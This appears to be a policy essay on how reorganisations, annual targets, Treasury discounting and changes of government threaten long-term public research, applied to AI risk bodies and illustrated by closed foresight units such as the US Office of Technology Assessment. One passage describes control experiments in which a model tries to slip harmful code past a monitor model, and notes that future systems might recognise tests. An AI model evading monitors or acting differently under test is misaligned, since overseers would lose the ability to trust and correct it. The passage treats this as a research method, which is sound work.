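A change of party leader can trigger a reorganisation without a general election. Britain changed prime minister four times between 2016 and 2022, each time through a party contest. Gordon Brown, who had also taken over between elections, created a department for universities and skills in 2007. Another department absorbed it within two years, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*. Rishi Sunak created a science department in February 2023, and Burnham chose to dismantle it in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026). Each change of leader is therefore another point at which a body inside such a department could be reorganised, and budget timetables do not show it.

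The first costs of a new department are offices, computer systems and extra staff. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) puts the direct cost at £15 million or more, and lost productivity at up to a further £34 million. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) instead gives £34 million as the total, made up of £15 million in direct costs and £19 million in lost productivity.

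Some mergers cost far more. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost about £170 million, mainly because its staff received a more generous pay settlement, though the Institute for Government calls this an outlier. The merger that produced the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover among one grade of its senior staff nearly doubled.

The productivity estimate assumes that a fifth of staff work 20 per cent less effectively for ten months, as Dunton explains in Civil Service World. Each affected person loses the equivalent of two months' work, or about 6 per cent of a three-year project. A loss of that size is a nuisance but seldom ends a project, although reorganisations often take longer than ten months. A small research unit is probably at greater risk from specialists leaving or from the new department's ministers wanting different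 work from it.

Reorganisation can also help. The Institute for Government accepts that governments sometimes need it to tackle long-term problems, force new issues onto the agenda or deal with poor performance. A body that has settled into easy, reportable work might do more long-horizon research under a new department.

A change of party has no predictable effect on research funding. PsyPost's *A 40-year study finds higher science funding under Republicans* describes an analysis of American appropriations from 1980 to 2020. The data end before Trump's second administration and the research cuts it sought.

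### When governments do invest for the long term

Democracies sometimes impose costs on today's voters for benefits that arrive decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied a century of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when this happens. He concluded that politicians must feel electorally safe enough to impose the cost, believe that the investment will produce the expected benefits, and have the institutional capacity to enact it despite opposition from organised groups that would rather not pay.

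Under a pension reform of the late 1990s, Canada's federal and provincial governments raised contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9 per cent in 2003, so that later workers would not face even higher rates. The reform survived even though almost every worker could see the increase on a payslip.

An AI risk body should meet the first condition easily. AISI's budget of £66 million a year is about £1 per person in Britain, so few voters would notice the cost. Organised opposition is also likely to be weaker for research than for regulation, since companies lose little when a government funds research. The second condition is harder to meet. Actuaries can forecast a pension fund's income with some confidence, but nobody can predict as confidently whether a given line of alignment research will work. The low cost also has a drawback, because a minister who closes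 a small research programme has little to fear from voters.

A shocking event, which political scientists call a focusing event, can suddenly make a distant risk urgent. In January 2005 experts described the flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Many of them lived in Los Angeles and Orange counties, though most of the money would be spent elsewhere.

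Engineers had warned about the condition of California's levees before Hurricane Katrina. The storm mainly drew attention to those warnings and revealed little new about the levees. An AI incident could also draw attention to existing warnings, but it might provide new evidence about what AI systems can do. A public body that changes course after an incident could be responding to the evidence or to the publicity, and only the evidence is clearly a sound reason to move research money.

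A focusing event can also draw money away from preparing for other dangers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal spending on preparedness shifted towards terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election.

Public attention usually fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem but the public does not. A dramatic event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution. People realise how much the solution will cost, interest declines, and the problem then gets only low and occasional attention for a long period. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood defences as one of their top two priorities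 for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of the city's voters put hurricane protection first, though the two polls asked slightly different questions.

Downs thought that institutions founded during the period of alarm usually survive it and keep having some effect. But they don't always finish their work. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the defences were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In California, by contrast, voters approved the borrowing while the danger was still on their minds, so the money did not depend on their staying worried.

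## How performance reporting favours harms that can be counted

An AI risk body with secure funding and a settled minister still has to show results, usually every year. In the letter setting out UKRI's settlement, Kendall also explained how the technology department, which then housed AISI, would judge its programmes. In the department's plans for digital technology and the life sciences, each action has one accountable owner "bound by metrics and headline targets". UKRI's objectives have measurable key results for each year. The metrics for a research programme can include patents, publications, citations and private investment.

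These are reasonable things to count, but a safety team could do well on all of them without making any AI system safer. Another team could spend four productive years on a hard problem and have almost nothing to enter in the annual return. A ten-year budget would remove most of such a team's renewal risk, but would not change what the team has to report each year.

### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied how rewards affect a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

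A simplified version of their model fits a research manager who divides effort between testing today's models (*t*₁), which ministers can count, and research on controlling future ones (*t*₂), which they cannot. The manager cares about both and values each unit of effort on either at *v*. Each unit of testing also brings an outside reward *s*, such as praise, promotion or a stronger budget bid. The cost of effort to the manager is:

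½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *k* *t*₁*t*₂

Here *k* lies between 0 and 1. It is high when work on one task makes the other harder, for example because both need the same few engineers. The manager adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

- for testing, *t*₁ + *k* *t*₂ = *v* + *s*
- for control research, *t*₂ + *k* *t*₁ = *v*

Solving the two equations gives:

- *t*₁ = [(1 − *k*)*v* + *s*] / (1 − *k*²)
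- *t*₂ = [(1 − *k*)*v* − *ks*] / (1 − *k*²)

The reward *s* enters the second solution with a minus sign, so a stronger reward for testing always reduces control research. If *v* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, a manager with no outside reward puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. A reward of 0.5 doubles testing to 1.33 and halves control research to 0.33. A reward of 1 raises testing to 2 and ends control research. Total effort rises throughout, from 1.33 to 2, so the body looks busier and more productive while its control research falls to zero.

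Caring more about the work only partly offsets the effect of the reward. If *v* were 2, a reward of 1 would still halve the amount of control research the manager does.

The result depends on the two tasks competing. If software built for testing also sped up control research, *k* would be negative and a reward for testing would increase both. This is plausible for some of AISI's work, since researchers who study how to oversee a model need good tests of what it can do, but less plausible for mathematical theory.

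The full model adds noisy measures and workers who dislike risk. It can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better to tie pay to neither task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also used the model to study how employers group tasks into jobs. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another, and tie pay to results only in the first. A public body could similarly give its testers and theorists separate managers and reporting rules, although the two groups would still compete for its budget.

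### Whether managers can see the work and its results

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs, their outcomes, both or neither. Outputs are what an agency's staff do each day, and outcomes are what changes in the world as a result.

| Type of agency | Can managers observe outputs? | Can managers observe outcomes? | Examples |
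|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, the post |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army in wartime |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, diplomacy |

Testing AI models is mostly procedural work. A minister can count the models a body has tested and read its reports, but can't observe the attacks that would have happened without the testing. Theoretical safety research looks more like coping work, at least in its early years, because a manager may be unable to tell whether a researcher's day went well, and the outcome is years away.

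Wilson thought that managers in coping agencies would concentrate on the parts of the job that were easiest to measure, because those are the easiest to control. He also warned that work with measurable results tends to displace work without them, even in agencies where managers can observe a good deal. An AI risk body does several kinds of work, so its managers would be comparing the two at every internal budget meeting.

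His categories came from case studies of American agencies and describe tendencies. Some universities and research councils rely on the judgement of other specialists to fund work that nobody can assess for years. An AI risk body could do the same, but a minister would have to trust experts whose conclusions the minister cannot check.

### Evidence from English health targets

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, examined the effects of annual targets in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each year from 2001 to 2005, officials published ratings of zero to three stars for all NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended heavily on a small number of key targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job.

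Reported performance improved, sometimes a great deal. In their longer paper of the same year, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood cited audit figures on emergency departments, which had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. The share of patients who spent longer than that in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004.

Some of the improvement came from gaming, meaning that staff met the target in ways that defeated its purpose. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent.

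The Bristol Eye Hospital is the case closest to the two-task model. It had a limited number of appointments, and managers met the target for new patients' appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, without anyone having to falsify anything.

*Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to look for three kinds of gaming known from Soviet planning, and found all of them in British public services. Managers held back performance so that next year's target would not rise, stopped improving once they reached a threshold, and neglected whatever the target left out. An AI risk body that had promised to test ten models a year could easily do the same, by delaying an eleventh test until January or by choosing ten models that were simple to test.

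This evidence shows that gaming happened, but it is much weaker evidence of how common it was. No one audited the NHS figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not separate real improvement from false reporting. The pressure on the NHS was also far stronger than any that AI risk bodies face. AISI is not ranked in a league table, and its director will not be dismissed for missing a target like the eight-minute one. However, neglect could go unnoticed for longer in AI risk work. Eye patients whose care is delayed eventually complain, and doctors notice when patients go blind, but a control project that loses two engineers to the testing team has no patients whose complaints or injuries would reveal the neglect.

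### How official appraisal discounts later benefits

Before a British department spends a significant sum, its officials must compare the costs and benefits of the options. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual that the Treasury has revised many times since, sets out how. Officials convert future benefits into their value today by discounting them at a fixed annual rate. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, discounted at a rate *r*, has a present value of:

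*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit of £100 million in 30 years is worth £100 million divided by 1.035^30, or about £36 million, today. None of this reduction is due to inflation, which officials remove before they discount.

HM Treasury's February guidance, *Discounting* (2026), explains how the 3.5 per cent discount rate was made up. Half a percentage point reflected people's preference for having things sooner. Two points reflected the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The remaining percentage point allowed for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks.

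That rate had stood since 2003 (York Health Economics Consortium, *The Social Discount Rate Shift*) but is no longer in force. The Treasury announced a cut to 3 per cent on 4 September 2026 (Parashuraman, Reuters), and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October Budget. At the new rate, the same £100 million in 30 years counts as about £41 million. The government will now review the rate every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in the independent review behind the change, and five more in part (University of York, 2026).

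*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) also recommended a special discount rate of 1.5 per cent for projects that act as insurance against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, if the Treasury agreed that a project qualified. Freeman and Groom reasoned that such projects bring most of their benefit when people have become much poorer and an extra pound is worth more than usual. Research to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI would have a good claim to this rate wherever the Treasury allowed it.

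The old formula, by contrast, added a percentage point to the discount rate for catastrophic risk. A greater chance of disaster would therefore have raised the rate and lowered the value of every distant benefit, including the benefit of preventing the disaster.

| Annual discount rate | £100 million in 6 years | £100 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (until October 2026) | £81 million | £36 million |
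| 3% (current standard rate) | £84 million | £41 million |
| 1.5% (proposed for disaster protection) | £91 million | £64 million |

For most AI safety research, the choice of discount rate matters less than these arguments suggest. A project that pays off in six years loses about 16 per cent of its value at the current rate, whereas needing five annual renewals, each with an 85 per cent chance of approval, would cut its chance of finishing by more than half. Discounting greatly reduces the estimated value of flood walls and nuclear waste stores, but it would do the same to AI work only if the benefits were decades away, and few people who work on advanced AI now expect to wait that long to see them.

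Estimating *B* is a bigger obstacle. Officials can estimate what a new railway would save travellers, but nobody can put a credible price on a theorem that might help someone oversee a system that does not yet exist. Freeman and Groom accepted that a standard rate is no use for the most complex, transformational projects and recommended a fuller analysis of their effects on welfare. *The Green Book* also leaves the final decision to ministers, who can fund a project without a clear ratio of benefits to costs but would still have to defend it alongside projects that have one.

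### A cyber trend and a control problem

AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided are nearly ideal for performance reporting. Evaluators collect tasks that take human experts anywhere from minutes to days, run each new model on them, and work out the task length at which it succeeds at a fixed rate, such as half the time. Each model adds a point to a chart with a clear trend.

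The slope is also easy to explain to a minister. The AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated that task length doubles every eight months, so it grows almost threefold in a year. Its February 2026 estimate was slightly faster than a doubling every five months, or more than fivefold in a year. AISI has a similar figure for how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models.

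These figures are limited measures of harm. Test tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack hard, such as defenders who respond to it, and a model's ability to carry out an attack does not show how many attacks will occur. But the figures are accurate enough to be useful, staff can update them within weeks of a model release, and a body that published nothing else would still appear well informed.

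A team that studies whether humans will be able to control AI systems much more capable than today's cannot test those systems, because nobody has built them. In its first year, the team might show that a promising oversight method fails when the AI system is cleverer than its overseer. That result is valuable because it could stop a developer from relying on the method, but in an annual report it looks like a year spent on something that did not work. If the team's work eventually prevents a disaster, critics can say that the disaster would never have happened anyway.

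The team can find things to count. For example, researchers can tell a current model to slip harmful code past a second model that acts as a monitor, and record how often the monitor catches it. If the catch rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent, the team can report a measurable improvement. But that improvement may not carry over to a future system, which might recognise the test or find tricks that no current model would use. Pressure to report could lead the team to keep raising the score on current models, where progress is visible, and to put off asking whether the score applies to later ones.

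In that case the drift would have happened within the topic, and an outsider who looked only at project titles would not see it. The team would still be working on control, and AISI's published research agenda would still list the subject.

### How measurement can help long-horizon work

Measurement can also bring a distant danger to ministers' attention, particularly when it shows a trend. Suppose that the best model can complete cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours, and a minister wants to know when models will manage tasks that take 160 hours, about a month's work. That twentyfold increase requires a little over four doublings, which would take almost three years if task length doubles every eight months, or less than two years if it doubles every five. A minister may find a forecast that falls within the current parliament more persuasive than essays on catastrophic risk, although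 the forecast depends on the trend continuing.

Climate science has a well-known precedent. In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the concentration was about 315 parts per million. The readings rose year after year, and the resulting curve did much to persuade people that a harm expected decades later had a cause they could already observe. The work was long-term, but each reading was a small output that could be reported. Budget cuts interrupted the measurements for some months in 1964, and Keeling spent years afterwards defending them against officials who regarded them as routine monitoring.

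The precedent suggests that measurement helps governments recognise a problem more than it helps them solve it. Governments learned from Keeling's curve that carbon dioxide was rising, but the curve did not make solar panels cheaper. A minister can likewise conclude from AISI's cyber trend that dangerous capabilities are coming, without a method of control being any closer. Whether the trend helps long-horizon work depends on what the minister funds next. If the minister funds research on control, testing will have brought in money for work that could never have produced such a chart itself. If the minister instead asks for a more detailed chart by the spring, the engineers who might have done that research will be working on the chart.

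## Government foresight units that were closed or redirected

A foresight unit is a public body that studies developments years or decades ahead. Governments have run such units for more than half a century, so they have been through far more budgets and elections than AI risk bodies have. Some lost their funding, staff or original purpose. Their histories show how this happens but not how often, because other units survived similar pressure.

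### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. At the time, members relied heavily on experts who worked for the president. During the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) says OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. These set out options for Congress without recommending one. In a farewell account of its work, OTA contrasted its deeper, more technical analysis with the Congressional Research Service's quick answers and GAO's evaluations of existing programmes.

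OTA's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its employees at 143 for most of its last decade, so it also used many contractors, especially for studies of technologies that did not yet exist.

The 1972 law gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) considerable independence from any one party. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policy and appointed its director for up to six years. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. But the law did not fund OTA, so it needed a new appropriation every year from the act that funds Congress.

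In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that their leaders soon announced a plan to abolish the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as part of the wider aims of their election platform, the Contract With America. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, less than 11 months after the election. Bill Clinton vetoed the first version of the act that ended its funding, for reasons unrelated to OTA, but an identical bill later became law.

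Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said the main reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. He told the House that OTA had "done a good job", but that any essential work could go to the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office or the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government. The new majority had also promised to cut Congress's own spending, though OTA accounted for less than 1 per cent of it.

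Other complaints were much older. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, passed on colleagues' accusations that OTA's studies were mediocre and went unused. Critics also objected that many reports took 18 months or more and arrived after Congress had decided. Conservatives accused OTA of bias, particularly over Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls but alleged that some staff had put discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, later defended the work, saying OTA had correctly judged that the technology would not perform as claimed.

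The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) never settled on a time horizon that satisfied Congress. Early critics thought it produced too many short analyses, while later critics thought it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

These complaints do not explain why OTA closed when it did. Most of them were more than a decade old, and OTA's budget had kept growing despite them, even while Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987. Congress cut off its funding only after Republicans had won the House as well.

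Later events allow a rough test of the claim that other bodies could do OTA's work. The House had voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, with a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million and 50 fewer jobs. The Senate appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the final law left the transfer out. Congress then turned to the National Academies, and its requests to them rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, but were back at the old level by 2001–02. The Academies' studies took 18 months on average, after six to nine months to arrange a contract, so they did not solve the problem of late reports.

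GAO took over part of OTA's role much later. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO published the result, on biometric technology for border security, in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments, with none between 2005 and July 2010. It set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, with plans to expand from 49 staff to as many as 140, and has since assessed subjects including generative AI. Other bodies therefore did little of OTA's work for many years, which weakens the duplication argument. Packard could have replied that Congress would have acted sooner if it had badly missed OTA.

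Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA by funding it again and appointing a new board. Members have often tried to revive it. Holt's bill of 2001 attracted 87 co-sponsors but did not get past a subcommittee. In 2016 the House rejected an amendment to give OTA $2.5 million by 223 votes to 179. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act for 2020 omitted it. Also in 2019, Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills that would have required a revived office to offer quick briefings and preliminary findings. These changes would have addressed the complaint about slow reports, but would probably have shifted some of the office's effort towards work that would be useful sooner.

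### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

Richard Nixon's administration set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare American military strength with that of other countries and look 20 to 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015 and served under eight presidents.

The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Even the higher figure was about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. The office had about a dozen staff and paid outside researchers for much of its work. A Pentagon directive set out the director's duties, and the department's leaders can change a directive without asking Congress.

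The Office of Net Assessment had faced pressure before 2025. It survived a proposed cut in 2013, and in 2015 a new defence secretary, Ash Carter, tried to broaden its work. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025) cites a Washington Post report that Carter's choice of Jim Baker to succeed Marshall reflected an interest in near-term threats as well as long-term studies. Carter had been secretary for less than three months, and the president had not changed.

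On 13 March 2025, less than eight weeks into Donald Trump's second term, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He directed that its civilian staff move to other jobs in the department, its military staff return to their services and its contracts end. He also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office to suit Hegseth's priorities. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and that the department remained committed to forward-looking assessments.

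The strongest case against the office concerned its management. On 7 February 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Hegseth that the office was not performing its mission and had wasted money. He asked for details of the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and the contracts it had awarded over the previous decade. Grassley later welcomed the closure and put the saving at more than $20 million a year (Lubin, 2025, *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*).

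One dispute concerned the office's contracts with an academic who had also been an informant in the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the office's records of work under those contracts. The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025) treated the contracts as a political scandal, but poor records would be a fair complaint against any office. Classified work on the distant future is also unusually hard for outsiders to check. If the office had produced few net assessments, Hegseth had a good reason to replace its managers, even if long-range analysis is valuable.

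Defenders pointed to the office's record on China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the office's analysts had foreseen China's military challenge decades before it became obvious, and stressed how little the office cost (CNAS, 2025). The China forecast is a notable success, but judging the office's forecasts would also require a list of its failures, and much of its work is secret. Some defenders also had a financial interest in the office's survival, because think tanks stood to lose research contracts. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make it worse at understanding Chinese strategy.

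Hegseth restored the Office of Net Assessment later in 2025, with lower standing and a smaller budget. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites a Washington Post report of the restoration dated 24 October 2025, about seven months after the original order. The restoration suggests that Hegseth did not reject long-range analysis altogether. But the cancelled contracts and scattered staff probably set back any research under way, and the office had less money to resume it.

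### The US intelligence community's Global Trends reports

American intelligence analysts began the *Global Trends* series in 1997 to help policymakers prepare for the world 15 to 20 years ahead. A new report usually appeared every four years, near the start of a presidential term. The Strategic Futures Group, which was part of the National Intelligence Council, wrote the recent editions. The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

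ODNI did not publish a separate budget for the group. The office had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, and officials planned to cut it to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Congress established the National Intelligence Council by law, but Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, abolished the group inside it without new legislation.

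Gabbard announced the decision on 20 August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, as part of a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) expected to save more than $700 million a year. Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for ending *Global Trends*. An ODNI fact sheet listed expected savings of $7 million to $40 million a year for each of four other parts of the organisation, but none for the Strategic Futures Group.

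ODNI said the group had neglected its purpose and used its work to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Breaking analytic standards would be a sound reason to reject a draft, but conflicting with the president's priorities would not, since intelligence forecasts are useful partly for showing leaders that their plans may fail. ODNI withheld the draft, so outsiders could not judge whether it had broken those standards.

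Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports former officials' view that the draft's warnings about climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, a former member of the National Intelligence Council, similarly accused Gabbard of censorship in an opinion piece, QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He credited earlier editions of Global Trends with anticipating global pandemics and increased migration. These critics may be inclined to defend a system they once worked in, but the fact sheet itself contains a complaint about the president's priorities, which supports part of their account.

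The publication schedule made such a conflict more likely. Analysts often prepared a report under one president and delivered it around the time the next took office. When the presidency changed parties, the new administration received a long-range forecast that its opponents' appointees had overseen.

Gabbard also redirected an organisation that remained open, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the intelligence agencies. According to the fact sheet, she directed it to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. This is an unusually explicit instruction to shorten a research body's time horizon, and it is an open political choice rather than drift, because Gabbard announced the change and gave a reason.

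The upheaval at ODNI continued after the reorganisation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that an acting director removed about 50 career and political staff within days in June 2026.

The decisions of 2025 affected the part of the American government where foresight had been strongest. First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020) summarises a survey by Joseph Greenblott and three colleagues of 19 federal agencies, 18 in the executive branch and one in the legislative branch. Defence and intelligence agencies had the most developed and best-funded practices. Most agencies had only half to two full-time-equivalent staff working on foresight. A unit of that size can disappear when one person retires or changes jobs, without anyone deciding to close it. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot show how many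 units disappeared this way.

The United States has no central office to coordinate foresight work. Government Executive's *A new federal office to gameplan for future crises?* (2024) describes a campaign for one by the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, a non-profit whose members have worked in government and industry. In APF's *A Bold Call for the Creation of a U.S. Office*, members of the alliance argued that futurists were scattered across departments with nobody to lead them. A central office could preserve expertise when a department lost interest, but a hostile president could close it with a single decision.

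### Three British bodies in 2010 and 2011

David Cameron's coalition government took office in May 2010 with a plan to reduce a large budget deficit. Within a year it had closed three bodies that did long-term work:

- The Strategy Unit, which Tony Blair's government formed in 2002, studied long-term policy problems for the prime minister from inside the Cabinet Office.
- The Sustainable Development Commission, founded in 2000, advised ministers on sustainability and monitored how well departments practised it.
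- The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, founded in 1970, produced about 30 detailed reports. One, in 1983, persuaded the government to phase out lead in petrol.

The Strategy Unit, the Royal Commission and the Sustainable Development Commission were all small. The Strategy Unit relied on a changing group of civil servants and outside recruits. The Royal Commission had part-time expert members and a small secretariat, and cost about £1 million a year. The Sustainable Development Commission was larger, with an annual budget of a few million pounds. Ministers could close all three without legislation because none had been set up by statute. The Strategy Unit was a team within a department, the Sustainable Development Commission was a government-owned company, and the Royal Commission existed under a royal warrant.

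In July 2010, about ten weeks after the government took office, Environment Secretary Caroline Spelman announced that both commissions would close. They closed the following March. Spelman argued that ministers had few other sources of environmental expertise when the Royal Commission was set up, but had many by 2010. They did have many sources of scientific advice in general, but few other bodies spent two or three years studying one environmental problem across all departments.

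Spelman also wanted sustainability to become part of every department's ordinary work, with the environment department overseeing progress. The Sustainable Development Commission replied that, by its own estimate, its advice had saved the government many times what it cost. Departments might have made some of those savings anyway. After the commission closed, Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee took on part of its monitoring, but had fewer specialist staff.

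The government closed the Strategy Unit with less public argument. It wanted a smaller centre of government and less control of departments from Whitehall. In early 2011, however, Cameron expanded the policy staff at 10 Downing Street. He evidently still wanted policy advice close at hand, but the new team had to deal with the government's immediate programme as well as longer-term questions.

These closures were part of a much broader reduction in public bodies. In October 2010 the Cabinet Office published a review of 901 public bodies and proposed to abolish 192 of them, most of which did not study the distant future. The two environmental commissions were easy to close because they were small, advisory and outside the main departments, but the same was true of many bodies that dealt with current problems.

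### Israel, Hungary and Sweden

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 by amending the law that governs the parliament's work. The commissioner, retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had a small staff and a five-year term. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in a dozen areas, including the environment, health and education. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him slow a bill down.

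When Shoham's term ended in 2006, an election year, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later repealed the provisions that had created the post. Members complained about the cost and about the commission's interference in their work. Some interference was part of the commissioner's job, since an opinion had to arrive in time to affect a bill. The commission had a legal mandate until the repeal, but it depended on the politicians whose bills it examined to appoint a commissioner.

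Hungary's parliament created the post of ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to it in 2008 for six years. With about 35 staff, Fülöp investigated complaints, commented on bills and could intervene against official decisions that threatened the environment.

Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. In 2011 it merged Hungary's four parliamentary ombudsmen into one office, effective January 2012. The government defended the change as simpler and more efficient, while critics saw it as part of a wider effort to weaken checks on its power. Fülöp became a deputy to the new chief ombudsman and resigned later in 2012. The post of deputy for future generations still exists, but it has a smaller staff and fewer powers, since the deputy must go through the chief ombudsman for most formal steps.

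The same reorganisation cut short the term of Hungary's data protection ombudsman. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, which requires data protection authorities to be independent. The ombudsman for future generations had no comparable protection from outside the country.

In October 2014 Swedish Prime Minister Stefan Löfven made Kristina Persson minister for strategic development and Nordic cooperation, and the press called her the "minister for the future". She had a small staff in the prime minister's office and set up working groups on the future of work, the green transition and global cooperation. Löfven had created the post without a statute, so he could abolish it without one.

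Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven abolished the post of minister for the future in a reshuffle in May 2016, about 19 months into the term and with no change of government. The foreign minister took over Nordic cooperation, but nobody inherited the title. Critics had questioned what the post achieved. Kristina Persson, who held it, could not easily answer them after so short a time, because her role was to influence other ministers and most of the results would have appeared in their departments.

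### Causes of the closures

Most of these units were closed or redirected for more than one reason. The table separates the reasons politicians gave from the cause that best fits the evidence.

| Body | When politicians ended or changed it | Main reasons they gave | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Under 11 months after Congress changed hands | Duplication, cost | Change of government and budget cutting |
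| Office of Net Assessment | Under 8 weeks into a new presidency | Priorities, alleged waste | Change of government and alleged waste |
| Strategic Futures Group | 7 months into a new presidency | Partisan bias, poor analysis | Conflict with those in power |
| Strategy Unit | Within a year of a new government | Smaller centre of government | Change of government |
| Two British environmental commissions | About 10 weeks into a new government | Cost, other sources of advice | Budget cutting |
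| Israel's commission | End of the first commissioner's term | Cost, interference | Conflict with those in power |
| Hungary's ombudsman | In the second year of a new government | Simplification | Change of government and conflict |
| Sweden's minister | 19 months into a term | Unclear results | Doubts about performance |

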